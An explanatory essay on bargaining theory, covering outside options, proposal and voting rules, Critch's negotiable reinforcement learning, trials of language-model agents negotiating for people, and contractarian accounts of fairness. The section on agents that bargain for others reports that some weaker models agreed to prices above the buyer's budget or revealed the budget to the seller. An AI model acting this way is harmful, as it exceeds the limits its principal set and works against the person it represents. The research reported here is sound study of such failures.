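A village with full stores can wait longer for an agreement than a village with hungry children, so patience is likely to add to the advantages of whoever is already better off. But patience doesn't always help when the parties don't know how much the other side stands to gain. In a model of a buyer and a seller that Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole published in 1983, the buyer sometimes does better by being more impatient.

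### Income during the talks and offers from elsewhere

Under Nash's solution, the pond gave A 20 extra units, so A got 70 and B got 30. Rubinstein's model gives the same result if A's people can fish the pond during the talks. Every season without agreement then brings A 40, so delay reduces only what A would get above 40. The villages bargain over the remaining 60 as they would bargain over 100 without the pond. If they are equally patient and make offers quickly, each gets about 30 of it.

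Suppose that instead of the pond, A has an offer from a landowner in another valley. He'll let A's people fish there for a catch of 40 a season, but only if they leave the lake for good. A can accept his offer whenever it refuses a proposal from B, but earns nothing while it stays to bargain. Without the landowner, A would get about 50 from the talks. Leaving would bring it only 40, so B can ignore a threat to leave, and the villages settle near 50 each.

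An *outside option* of this kind affects the agreement only if it is worth more than the party would get by staying. If the landowner offered 60, B would have to match it, but B wouldn't have to give A anything beyond that. For equally patient villages, the two kinds of fallback lead to these divisions, with A's share first:

| Value of A's fallback | A receives it while talks continue | A receives it only by leaving for good |
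|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60–40 | 50–50 |
| 40 | 70–30 | 50–50 |
| 60 | 80–20 | 60–40 |

A fallback of 40 can therefore give A 20 extra units or none. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) criticise economists for often "naively" treating outside options as fallbacks in Nash's solution. They tested that method against the strategic prediction that an option is irrelevant unless the bargainer would go elsewhere. The strategic prediction did well in comparison.

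Kahn and Munighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, tested the theory more broadly. They varied the discount factors, the outside options, the chance that talks would break down and who moved first, in every combination. The results largely refuted the theory's predictions, and the outcomes were often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, where the theory predicted a difference between two conditions, behaviour tended to differ in the same direction.

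Data from a real market also support the direction of the theory more than its details. In 2020 the economists Matthew Backus, Thomas Blake, Brad Larsen and Steven Tadelis published a study of bargaining over more than 25 million eBay listings. People with stronger bargaining positions and better outside options got better results. But models in which each side knows the other's situation predict immediate agreement, and only about a third of the exchanges ended that way. Buyers and sellers often made gradual concessions in response to each other's, and they favoured offers that split the difference between the last two. The researchers suggest that norms of behaviour may explain this, in which case bargaining relies on some existing norms before it produces new ones.

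An outside option can hurt the party that has it. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren considers a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer values a good. A buyer who values it little can show this by responding slowly. If the seller can break off the talks and sell on the open market, slow responses are less useful as a signal. A buyer who values the good highly then can't always accept the seller's offer at once, and the seller ends up worse off. This result depends on one side not knowing the other's valuation, so it doesn't apply to the villages if each knows what the lake is worth to the other.

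### The right to make proposals

If the villages can make only one offer before the talks end, whoever makes it has a large advantage. Suppose A has its pond. If A makes the only offer, it can ask for the whole catch, since B would get nothing by refusing. If B makes the only offer, it needs to give A just 40 and can keep 60.

Making the first offer can also be a disadvantage. Suppose the only norms on the table are 60–40 and 50–50, delay costs nothing and nobody may repeat an offer. If A proposes 60–40, B can refuse and propose 50–50, and A will accept because the alternative is its pond. If A proposes 50–50, B accepts. So A gets 50 if it goes first, but would get 60 if B went first, because B would then have to accept 60–40. Nejat Anbarci, who analysed this procedure in 1993, showed that with longer lists the parties settle on a norm that is about equally high in both their rankings, so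 the order of moves can decide only between two neighbouring norms.

When more than two parties decide by majority vote, the proposer can also choose whom to leave out. David Baron and John Ferejohn modelled this in 1989. Suppose three fishers, each with one vote, have to divide a catch of 100. A lottery gives each an equal chance of being picked to propose a division, and two votes pass it. If the proposal fails, the lottery picks a proposer again.

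If the fishers lose nothing by delay, each can expect an average of 33.3 from a new lottery, since their positions are identical, so he will vote for any division that gives him at least that much. The proposer needs only one other vote, so he offers 33.3 to one partner, gives the third fisher nothing and keeps 66.7. Each fisher has a one-in-three chance of being the proposer who gets 66.7 and a one-in-three chance of being the partner who gets 33.3, which averages to the 33.3 assumed at the start.

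For an odd number n of voters with the same discount factor d, the proposer's share is

1 − d(n − 1)/(2n)

With three voters and a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer keeps 70%. With 1,001 voters and no discounting, the proposer still keeps slightly over half, so one villager could keep half the catch while 500 others shared the rest and 500 got nothing. These results assume that voters ignore what happened in earlier rounds. If they can punish one another for earlier offers, five or more sufficiently patient voters can sustain almost any division.

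A better chance of proposing may not lead to a larger share on average. Suppose one of the three fishers has a one-half chance of proposing, the other two have a quarter each, and no one loses anything by delay. In equilibrium, the other two always choose each other as partners, so he gets 66.7 when he proposes and nothing otherwise, for an average of 33.3. Each of the others also averages 33.3. If delay causes a small loss, he averages slightly more than the others.

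A monopoly on proposals is much more valuable. If the same fisher makes every proposal, the other two have to compete to be his partner. Each might be left out next time, so each will accept a little less than he hopes to get as a partner later. Repeating this reasoning reduces the share the proposer must offer for a vote to zero, so he keeps the whole catch even though all three fishers have equal votes.

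Laboratory tests confirm part of the model. In several experiments in the early 2000s, Guillaume Fréchette, John Kagel and colleagues had small groups divide money by majority vote. With experience, proposers usually offered money to just enough members to win the vote and gave the others little or nothing. But they kept less for themselves than the model predicts. In groups of three, a proposer often split the money about evenly with one partner, because people tended to reject offers that the model predicts they would accept. The proposer's main power seems to be deciding who is included, while partners limit how much the proposer can keep.

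### Unanimity and hold-outs

If all three fishers have to agree, the proposer must offer 33.3 to each of the other two and keeps 33.3. Unanimity removes the proposer's advantage in this model when delay carries no penalty. It also protects the third fisher, who got nothing under majority rule. But unanimity favours anyone willing to hold out.

Suppose ten crews fish a lake, and using wider nets would raise the total catch by 20, but only if every crew switches. Divided equally, the gain would be 2 per crew. If nine crews have already agreed to accept 1 each, the tenth can ask for the remaining 11, because without it nobody gains anything. Every crew would therefore like to sign last, and if they all wait, they may never adopt the wider nets. Under a rule that let any nine crews go ahead and still get most of the benefit, no single crew could hold out for so much.

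Groups can reduce this problem by putting one package to everyone at once, to take effect only if all accept it. No crew can then wait until the others have committed. But somebody has to write the package, so the group must still decide who has the right to propose it. A crew with plenty of savings can also reject the package and hope for a better one, while a poorer crew may have to accept it.

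Unanimity also favours the status quo. If the existing norm gives A 70 fish and B 30, B can't change it without A's consent, and A has no reason to agree unless it gets something in return. The same rule would protect B just as well if the existing norm gave B 95. So who benefits from a unanimity rule depends on which norm is in place when the group adopts it.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the best-known case for unanimity in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They distinguish *external costs*, the losses people suffer when others make decisions they object to, from *decision costs*, the time and effort of reaching agreement, including dealing with hold-outs. Raising the required majority reduces external costs, which disappear under unanimity, but increases decision costs.

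A majority can pass a measure that does more harm than good. For example, a norm that gave 501 villagers a gain of 1 each and the other 499 a loss of 2 each would pass by majority vote, though the total loss would exceed the total gain by 497. It would fail under unanimity, but a norm whose gains exceeded its losses could still pass, because the winners could compensate the losers. Buchanan and Tullock therefore treat unanimity as the ideal and depart from it only to save on decision costs. For each type of decision, they recommend whichever majority minimises the sum of decision costs and the losses people expect from being outvoted. They also want everyone to agree on the voting rules beforehand, when people are less certain which side they'll be on.

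The political theorists Brian Barry and Douglas Rae objected that doing nothing can also harm people. If A's tannery pollutes the lake, a unanimity rule lets A block a ban, and B's people have to live with the pollution. Buchanan and Tullock count the losses of people who opposed a measure that passed, but not the losses of people who supported one that failed. If the two count equally, the utilitarian argument for simple majority rule applies here too. This is a good objection. The case for unanimity is much stronger where people have a fair claim to what they hold than where the distribution is in dispute.

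### Parties with different beliefs

The villages have so far agreed on what each norm would lead to. Harsanyi's theorem, with its fixed weights, also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes. If the parties have different beliefs, an efficient agreement may have to change the weights over time.

In an example from *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If they share the cake equally, each gets a value of 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second plan, which is effectively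 a bet on the colour.

No fixed weights can produce this plan. If the robot puts a weight of more than 2/3 on Alice's utility, it always gives her the whole cake. If the weight is below 1/3, it always gives the whole cake to Bob, and in between it always cuts the cake in half. Ties at exactly 1/3 or 2/3 don't help, because either Alice or Bob would still expect at most 20.

Critch proves a general result for a machine, or any other agent, that acts for two parties and makes a series of observations. He assumes that the agent may also choose at random between plans at the start. This makes the set of expected utilities convex, so every efficient plan maximises

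w₁E₁(u₁) + w₂E₂(u₂)

for some weights w₁ and w₂, where E₁ is an expectation by the first party's beliefs and E₂ by the second's. Each expectation is a sum over the possible observations, and each party multiplies the value of what follows an observation by its own probability for it. After an observation o, the agent must therefore choose what maximises

w₁P₁(o)E₁(u₁ given o) + w₂P₂(o)E₂(u₂ given o)

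where P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that the parties had given to o. In effect, each party's weight has changed in proportion to how strongly it expected what happened. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. When both parties have the same beliefs, the ratio of the weights stays fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

Suppose the villages appoint a warden to set the norms for the lake. A thinks there is an 80% chance that the trout will outnumber the perch in any given season, while B puts it at 40%. Each time this happens, A's weight doubles relative to B's. After three such seasons, weights that started equal would be eight to one in A's favour. The weights shift because each village expected to gain from this when they made the agreement, not because either set out to reward accurate predictions.

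This result has less moral force than it may seem. The cake plan is better for both people only by their own beliefs, which can't both be accurate. Someone who thought red and green equally likely would expect the bet to give each of them 15, which is less than the 20 each would get from sharing. Critch's result also requires Alice and Bob to know each other's beliefs and still disagree, because otherwise one of them might learn something from the other's opinion. If the agreement depends on the beliefs they report, both may have reason to misstate them. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights either, and a plan that serves Alice and ignores Bob also counts as efficient. Critch notes that a full theory would have to account for what each party could get without an agreement.

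Once a party has lost the bet, it may want to leave. Desai, Critch and Russell simulated this in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, using an agent crossing a small grid that represents ice. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would work. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that a move would fail a fifth of the time. In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. The losing party's expected reward, estimated by running 100 simulations from each position, stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In a world where moves could fail, the agent's first move failed, and the party that had ruled this out immediately lost all its influence.

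In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) apply the same reasoning to contracts and treaties, and suggest that making the implicit bets explicit could help parties reach agreement. They add that the parties must be willing to keep to the contract after its bets are settled. That could be difficult on the lake, because if B has lost nearly all its influence over the warden, B's 700 people have little reason to obey the warden's norms unless leaving would be worse or A can enforce them.

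### Skill, and agents that bargain for others

Nash assumed that both parties were equally skilled at bargaining. The effect of skill is hard to measure among people because skilled negotiators often also differ from others in wealth, experience and confidence. Trials in which language models bargain for people avoid some of this difficulty, since researchers can change the negotiator and keep everything else the same.

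Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models bargain for simulated buyers and sellers over the prices of real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller's agent was given the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent was given a budget. To measure the effect of unequal skill, they took DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three others as weak ones, and compared 39 cases in which every pairing had reached a deal. With a strong model on both sides, buyers got an average discount of about 6%. Compared with those deals, sellers with a weak agent received 9.5% less on average and 14% less in the worst case, while buyers with a weak agent paid between 1% and 2% more.

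Some agents also worked against their own side. Two of the weaker models made deals above the buyer's budget in 6% and 12% of cases. Others revealed the budget early, and the seller then aimed for that amount, which was sometimes above the list price. Agents with larger budgets bargained less hard and got smaller discounts for their buyers, whereas in most theoretical models of bargaining a richer party does at least as well as a poorer one. The models in this trial are old by now, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones.

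Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a trial in which the language model developer had AI agents trade real goods for 69 of its employees. A model first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the employees' behalf, with a budget of $100 each and no further instructions. Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees then exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

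In the mixed markets, people with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference is about an eighth of the $20 mean price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. These estimates cover only completed sales, so they may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. The participants were volunteers from one company, and Anthropic describes the trial as a pilot.

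The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice that they were doing worse. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people's satisfaction with an agreement is weak evidence that the bargaining was fair, at least when they can't see what a better negotiator would have got them.

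Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its sales or prices. Anthropic notes that this is in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's instructions and demographic characteristics affected their agents' performance. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites the same study as finding that results still vary considerably between the people whom agents represent. Delegating a negotiation to agents therefore may not put everyone on an equal footing, even if they all use the same model.

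It is less clear what makes one agent a better negotiator than another. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that knowing what the other side wanted wasn't enough for agents to bargain well over several issues at once. A skilled negotiator gives way on issues that matter more to the other side and asks for concessions on issues that matter more to her. The agents worked out the other side's preferences accurately and often responded to them, but they didn't reliably ask for something valuable in return. The final agreements depended much more on the opening offers than on how much each side valued the issues. Requiring the agents to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession made single moves look more strategic, but it didn't make the final agreements more efficient.

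Pushing for a larger share can also mean fewer agreements. In Zhu and colleagues' trial, GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but closed relatively few deals, so it didn't earn the most overall. In the trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), software that calculated the most profitable offers from its estimates of the other players gained the most, but other players often rejected its offers. Human players seemed to follow unwritten rules of fairness. The researchers warn that frequent rejections could be harmful where people deal with each other repeatedly or care about their reputation, as neighbours on a lake usually do.

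## The view that a norm may reflect bargaining power

If villages A and B bargain over the lake, A gets 70 and B gets 30, although B has more than twice as many people. Some philosophers and economists think such a norm can be legitimate. Many of them are *contractarians*, who hold that moral norms get their authority from the fact that self-interested people would agree to them.

The case for this view starts with the question of why someone living under a norm should hold back when she would rather not. Gauthier (1979), in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, imagines greedily taking the largest piece of cake. If somebody complains that this isn't fair, he can agree and go on eating, because he wanted the largest piece, not a fair one. An appeal to fairness only moves people who already care about fairness, but someone who does better under a norm than she would without one has a reason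 to accept it, whatever she cares about.

On the lake, equal shares per head would leave A's people worse off than their pond does, so they would go back to it and B would get nothing. Contractarians conclude that A has to get more because it gives up more by agreeing. They can also deny that 70–30 favours A, since each village gains 30 over having no agreement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes another attraction of this approach. If a norm gives even selfish people a reason to comply, it can survive when some people turn out to be selfish. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that a few self-seekers can lead everyone else to behave the same way. But norms designed for egoists may be needlessly bad for people who trust one another, such as two villages on good terms that might not need to pay anybody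 to weigh the fish.

### Equal concessions

The philosopher David Gauthier developed the most influential theory of this kind. In one of his examples, several factories each find it cheapest to release waste into the air, even though the pollution costs them more in total than cleaner disposal would. They could all gain from an agreement to clean up if those that benefit most compensated the others. But they would have to settle on one of many possible agreements, and each factory would then have a reason to break it.

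To choose among the agreements, Gauthier compares what the parties concede. Let u be what a party gets, d its fallback and m the most it could get while the others still receive their fallbacks. Its *relative concession* is

(m − u)/(m − d)

which is 0 if the party gets everything it could hope for and 1 if it gains nothing. On the lake, A's range runs from 40 to 100 and B's from 0 to 60.

| Division (A–B) | A's concession | B's concession |
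|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 70–30 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 80–20 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Under Gauthier's principle of *minimax relative concession*, the parties choose the agreement that makes the largest concession as small as possible, which here is 70–30. With two parties, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which violates Nash's independence axiom. Gauthier argued against that axiom in *Bargaining and Justice* (1985).

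His argument for the principle relies on the parties being equally rational. In any division of the lake, at least one village has to concede half or more. If it were irrational for A to concede half, it would be irrational for B too, and the villages would never agree. But both gain by agreeing, so conceding half must be rational. Neither village needs to concede more than half, and a rational party doesn't concede more than it needs to.

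Gauthier thinks the same division is fair. By his definition, one party profits at another's expense when its share is possible only because the other concedes more than anybody has to. At 80–20, A concedes only a third, which requires B to concede two thirds. Since nobody has to concede more than half, A profits at B's expense.

This still leaves the problem of David Hume's "sensible knave", who generally keeps agreements but breaks one whenever he can profit safely. Gauthier replies that an agreement is useful only if people can expect one another to keep it, so if it is rational to make an agreement, it is also rational to keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that people who are disposed to keep agreements with others of the same disposition can gain their trust and cooperate with them. A knave misses these benefits, at least if his neighbours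 can tell what he is like.

### Which fallbacks count

Equal concessions are only as fair as the fallbacks the parties start from. Gauthier illustrated this with a story about two islands. The Purple People have built an orderly and just society, while the Green People live in squalor and are about to run out of resources. The Greens can't cross the sea, and the Purples could wipe them out without fear of retaliation.

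Some Purples want to share their wealth with the Greens until overall well-being is as high as possible. Others want to trade with them on terms that start from how both peoples live now, and others want to leave them alone. The "Hobbists" propose to kill the Greens and take their island. If the Purples would kill the Greens without an agreement, and would do best that way, no agreement could make the Purples better off, so the principle of equal concessions has nothing to apply to. Gauthier wanted to say that the Greens have rights, but he admitted in 1979 that he could say this only by adding a restriction on the starting point.

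Gauthier (1986) set out this restriction in *Morals by Agreement* and called it the *proviso*. It excludes from a party's fallback anything the party gained by making others worse off. He based it on the philosopher Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who had written that people who take land should leave "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier therefore rejected the economist James Buchanan's view that bargaining starts from whatever happens when people don't cooperate. He also rejected Harsanyi's use of the outcome in which both sides carry out their threats.

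If A's people dug their pond without harming anyone, their fallback of 40 counts and they get 70. If they instead made the pond by damming a stream that supplied B's drinking water, the proviso removes the 40, so both villages start from 0 and each gets 50. If the stream had also held trout worth 20 to B, B's fallback would be 20, and A would get 40 and B 60. The proviso also excludes threats to burn nets or break dams, so nobody could increase their share by making them.

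It isn't always obvious who has worsened whose position. Under Gauthier's test, you worsen someone's position if they would have fared better without you there. Without A, nobody would foul B's nets and B could fish the whole lake, but A could say the same about B. Gauthier allows people to harm others to avoid worsening their own position. That exception presumably covers both villages here, and in a long dispute each side may be able to claim it.

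Gauthier argues that purely self-interested people would accept the proviso because they won't willingly keep an agreement that rewards someone for having coerced them. This is plausible for B, whose 700 people could cause a lot of trouble over a dammed stream, but the Greens can't cause any trouble for the Purples. For the Greens, the proviso has to rest on the conviction that killing them would be wrong. That conviction is surely correct, but it doesn't come from a theory of rational bargaining.

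The proviso also leaves many inequalities in place. If A's pond is a natural spring on A's side of the hill, nobody has worsened anyone's position and A keeps its advantage. Lehning points out in *Right Constraints?* that any unfairness in the starting position carries over into the outcome of the bargain. In *Bargaining for Justice*, Hardin calls Gauthier's account of justice partial because it covers only the gains from cooperation. In the lake example, Gauthier's account divides 60 of the 100 fish and takes the other 40 as given.

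### Fairness norms as a way to choose among stable outcomes

In *Social Contract II*, Binmore (1988) shares Gauthier's aim but disagrees with him about the starting point, the division and the reason for keeping agreements. He finds the arguments for the proviso ad hoc and doubts that a theorist can choose the starting point. He also thinks that people can't bind themselves to act against their own interests without some means of enforcement. To assume a duty to keep agreements would be to assume part of what a theory of the social contract should explain.

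Binmore models society as a game with many *equilibria*, outcomes in which nobody can gain by changing only her own behaviour. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. On his account, morality is a system of rules for selecting and sustaining one of these equilibria. A norm therefore has to be self-policing, meaning that each person follows it because the others do and because they would react if she didn't.

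In one of Binmore's examples, two criminals want to exchange heroin for money. Neither can go to court, so whoever hands over first may get nothing. They can reduce the risk by exchanging in many small steps. Suppose each step costs the giver one cent and is worth a dollar to the receiver. Strict game theory still predicts that they will never start. Whoever moves last will keep her cent, so the other has no reason to take the step before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Binmore replies that real people don't care about a cent, and that once we allow for this, honest exchange can be stable.

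Changing a norm raises the same difficulty. Suppose the villages follow a wasteful norm that gives A 50 and B 20, and a better norm would raise the total to 100. Binmore would take the existing norm as the fallback, because the villages keep following it while they talk. Nash's solution gives each village half of the extra 30, so they agree on 65–35 and move there in stages. If both gain at the same rate, they pass through 57.5–27.5, and new talks at that point would still lead to 65–35. But if A receives its whole gain first, the villages are at 65–20, and A can reopen the talks and ask for 72.5–27.5. B therefore has good reason to insist that both gain at the same rate.

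Mutual consent, like a unanimity rule, can't change a norm that is already efficient. Binmore concedes that this sounds complacent. He adds that an arrangement that leaves many people without basic necessities may not be stable to begin with, since those people have little reason to respect the property of the rich if they have the power not to.

In later books, including *Natural Justice* (2005), Binmore thinks fairness norms evolved to help groups settle on one of many stable outcomes without fighting over it. In his account, people ask what they would accept if they didn't know which position they would occupy. To answer, they need a standard for comparing one person's gains with another's. They learn this standard from their culture, and it changes over time in response to bargaining power. If circumstances stay the same for long enough, the division people consider fair becomes the one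 they would have reached by bargaining openly.

In the case where B's people were cautious and their utility was the square root of their catch, bargaining gave A 80 and B 20, so A gained 40 on its scale and B gained about 4.5 on its own. If one unit of B's utility comes to count for about nine of A's, both villages seem to gain equally at 80–20, and people regard that division as fair. If better nets then raise the catch to 130, equal gains by the old standard require 94 for A and 36 for B, while a new round of bargaining would lead to 100 and 30. The fairness norm therefore protects B until the standard adjusts to the new situation.

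This theory may explain why people regard certain divisions as fair, but it gives B's people little basis for objecting to 80–20 once everyone is used to it. Binmore wouldn't count this as an objection to using Nash's solution. He says the solution has no merit as an ethical concept and only predicts what self-interested people would agree to, so it should be judged only on whether that prediction is accurate.

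### Moral facts as slightly idealised norms

Nick Bostrom's draft notes, *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), connect power and moral truth more directly. He suggests that norms grow out of people's attempts to predict what will make others angry with them. He suggests that groups then develop norms by explicit or implicit agreement, and that powerful or prestigious individuals and coalitions have more say.

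The resulting norm doesn't always suit the powerful. In what Bostrom calls "norm invasion", part of a group adopts a norm and spreads it by blaming people who don't comply. A group may also adopt a norm without foreseeing where it will lead. "Help anyone in need!" might be good for a small village, but it becomes very demanding once the villagers meet large numbers of strangers whom they could easily help.

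For Bostrom, a society's moral norms are the rules that would describe people's reactions if those reactions were slightly idealised. These can differ from the rules people state, because people can misdescribe their own attitudes, and from the actual pattern of blame, because some blame rests on mistakes. Suppose villagers condemn a fisher for taking more than her share because their scales were faulty. They would stop if they knew this, so she did nothing wrong. Bostrom idealises only a little because accused people can often point out a simple error, but they can't make their neighbours think carefully for a million years. If there are definite facts about these idealised reactions, then moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, may be true in some sense.

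On this account, if A's influence has produced a 70–30 norm, and well-informed villagers would still condemn anyone in B who took more, taking more is wrong in their society. If the villages have separate norms and neither view would prevail under slight idealisation, both views are mistaken. Bostrom recommends that communities in this position develop shared norms, which will probably require compromise.

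He distinguishes this from some forms of contractarianism. Norms emerge from a continuing process in which influence rises and falls, rather than from one real or hypothetical deal based on fixed interests. The parties to this process can include institutions, cultural tendencies, AI systems and the different parts of one person's mind, as well as whole persons.

Bostrom raises the worry that his account comes too close to saying that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must. He first replies that norms may come to protect the weak. An elite faction might promise ordinary people equal consideration in return for help against a rival faction, or altruistic people might support such norms. Powerful people who care about the weak can also help them by influencing norms or by spending their own resources. He also speculates that much more powerful beings elsewhere in the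 cosmos might have established a "higher morality", which might require some care for the weak.

Another reply concerns the meaning of moral words. If we had developed the norm "Might makes right", it seems to follow that mistreating powerless people would have been permissible. Bostrom answers that our word "permissible" may refer to a fixed standard, set by our actual norms. People in a society with the other norm could then truly call such mistreatment "permissible" in their language, but it would still be impermissible in our sense of the word.

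These replies give the weak little security. The first group shows how norms might come to protect them, but only if someone with influence wants this or is willing to trade for it. The point about language helps only where norms already condemn mistreatment. Suppose the villages' norm is that B's people don't matter. Anyone in B who objects would then be wrong by the standard that fixes the meaning of the villages' moral words, unless a slight idealisation would change the others' minds or a higher morality supports her objection. Bostrom himself wonders whether anything depends on the linguistic point.

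### A range of stable divisions

A's threat to leave if it gets too little justifies giving A at least 40, but not the other 30 it gets in a 70–30 division, because both villages gain from any division that gives A between 40 and 100. Nash also had to add some uncertainty to his model of demands to narrow such a range to a single division.

Stability can even be a reason for a norm to be less sensitive to power. Suppose the pond's yield varies between 20 and 50 from one decade to the next. Under Nash's solution, the agreed division would range from 60–40 to 75–25, and the villages would have to renegotiate every time the pond silted up or recovered. A fixed norm of 55–45 would always give both villages more than their fallbacks. It would also avoid quarrels over how much the pond is worth, which A has reason to exaggerate.

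A contractarian could reply that A would be foolish to accept 55 when it could get 75. That depends on how hard it is to reopen the question and how B would respond. If B's people regard 55–45 as settled and would rather let the talks fail than give more, A does best to accept 55.

Other views also appeal to stability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the philosopher John Rawls shared the concern with stability, even though he wanted to keep bargaining power out of the principles of justice. Any workable norm has to be stable, and divisions that reflect bargaining power to very different degrees can meet that requirement.

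### Why equally rational parties should concede equally

To get from a range of divisions to a single one, Gauthier relies on the claim that equally rational parties make equal concessions. Binmore objects that this argument uses "concession" in two senses. Gauthier means the fraction in his formula when he says that a rational party wants to minimise its concession, but he seems to mean a move in a negotiation when he says that nobody can expect another rational person to make a concession that she wouldn't make herself. It is reasonable to think that two rational people would act alike in identical circumstances, but A has a pond and B doesn't, so the argument requires their circumstances to be equivalent in some relevant way. Gauthier doesn't defend the assumption that conceding the same fraction makes their circumstances equivalent.

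In 2014, John Thrasher made a broader criticism that applies to theories of justice based on Nash's solution as well as Gauthier's. He argued that the symmetry axiom, which requires equal gains in identical situations, doesn't follow from rationality and is a substantive restriction on what people may agree to.

In the lake example without the pond, the villages' situations are identical, but if both expect B to insist on 60 and A to ask for 40, neither makes a mistake by acting as expected. Rational parties need compatible expectations, but these don't have to be of a 50–50 split. Contractarians who add symmetry because it is fair rely on a moral premise, although they set out to derive morality from nonmoral premises.

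Binmore cites a result by the economist Alvin Roth that, without symmetry, the other main conditions behind Nash's solution, including scale invariance and independence, lead to a weighted Nash solution but don't determine the weights. A could therefore get anything from 40 to 100.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Johanna Thoma defended such assumptions in 2015. Thoma argued that we can derive symmetry without moral premises once we are clear about what question contractarians are asking. She describes what the parties must believe when they reach an agreement, but she doesn't show that their beliefs could settle on only one division.

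A different reply is to model the negotiation itself. Binmore uses Rubinstein's alternating-offers model, in which the bargaining weights depend on how patient the parties are. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness makes the talks more likely to break down. Whoever has the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so less reason to be tough, which pushes the parties towards a 50–50 split. These models explain equal shares without assuming that rational people must divide things equally. But the shares are equal only if the parties are equally patient or equally strong, which rational people need not be.

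In 1993 Gauthier switched to Nash's solution, and in 2013 he stopped treating the problem as one of bargaining between people who each maximise their own utility. He proposed instead that rational people are cooperators who don't leave joint gains unused, and that they should choose the agreement that makes the smallest *proportionate gain* as large as possible. A party's proportionate gain is the share it receives of the most it could have gained by cooperating. In the lake example, this is again a half for each village at 70–30. *Rational Deliberation*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that Gauthier came to think that the orthodox theory of rational choice was mistaken and that a theory based on cooperation should replace it. Moehler (2016), in *Orthodox rational choice contractarianism*, agrees that the orthodox theory can't justify Gauthier's principle.

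The revised theory reaches the same result but loses much of the original's appeal. The original was supposed to give the greedy cake-eater a reason to accept the norm whatever he cared about. The revised theory gives him that reason only if he is already a cooperator, so someone who simply maximises his own utility can reject the argument.

Contractarians could instead openly accept symmetry as a modest moral premise. On this premise, neither village has a better claim to what remains after they subtract their fallbacks, so they should divide it equally. Both villages might accept this, but B could then ask why equal treatment should begin only after A has set aside 40 for its pond. Rawls objected that such a division gives to each "according to his threat advantage".

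## The view that bargaining power must be kept out

Rawls first raised this objection in 1958, in a footnote about two musicians. The example comes from a lecture in which the philosopher Richard Braithwaite (1955) tried to show that game theory could help people settle practical moral problems.

### Two musicians in adjoining flats

Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, live next door to each other and have to decide who plays on which evenings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives their utilities as follows:

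| | Luke's utility | Matthew's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew plays | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Matthew and Luke would each most like to play alone, and next most like to hear the other play alone. Luke would rather have silence than have both play at once, but Matthew would rather both played. Braithwaite assumed that both would play if they couldn't agree. That is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew, so Matthew has a threat advantage.

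If Matthew plays alone on a fraction t of the evenings and Luke on the rest, Luke gains 1 − t/2 over his fallback and Matthew gains (1 + 7t)/9. Braithwaite wanted the two gains to be equal, so he needed a common unit of utility. According to Suppes's (1958) review of *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite assumed that if one musician kept to his safest strategy, the other would gain by switching from his own safest strategy to the one that most limits his opponent, and that this gain would be the same for both men. With these payoffs, five of Matthew's units count as much as six of Luke's. Equal gains then require t to be 26/43, so Matthew plays on 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's. Suppes doubted that the geometrical arguments for this unit would do much to persuade the two men.

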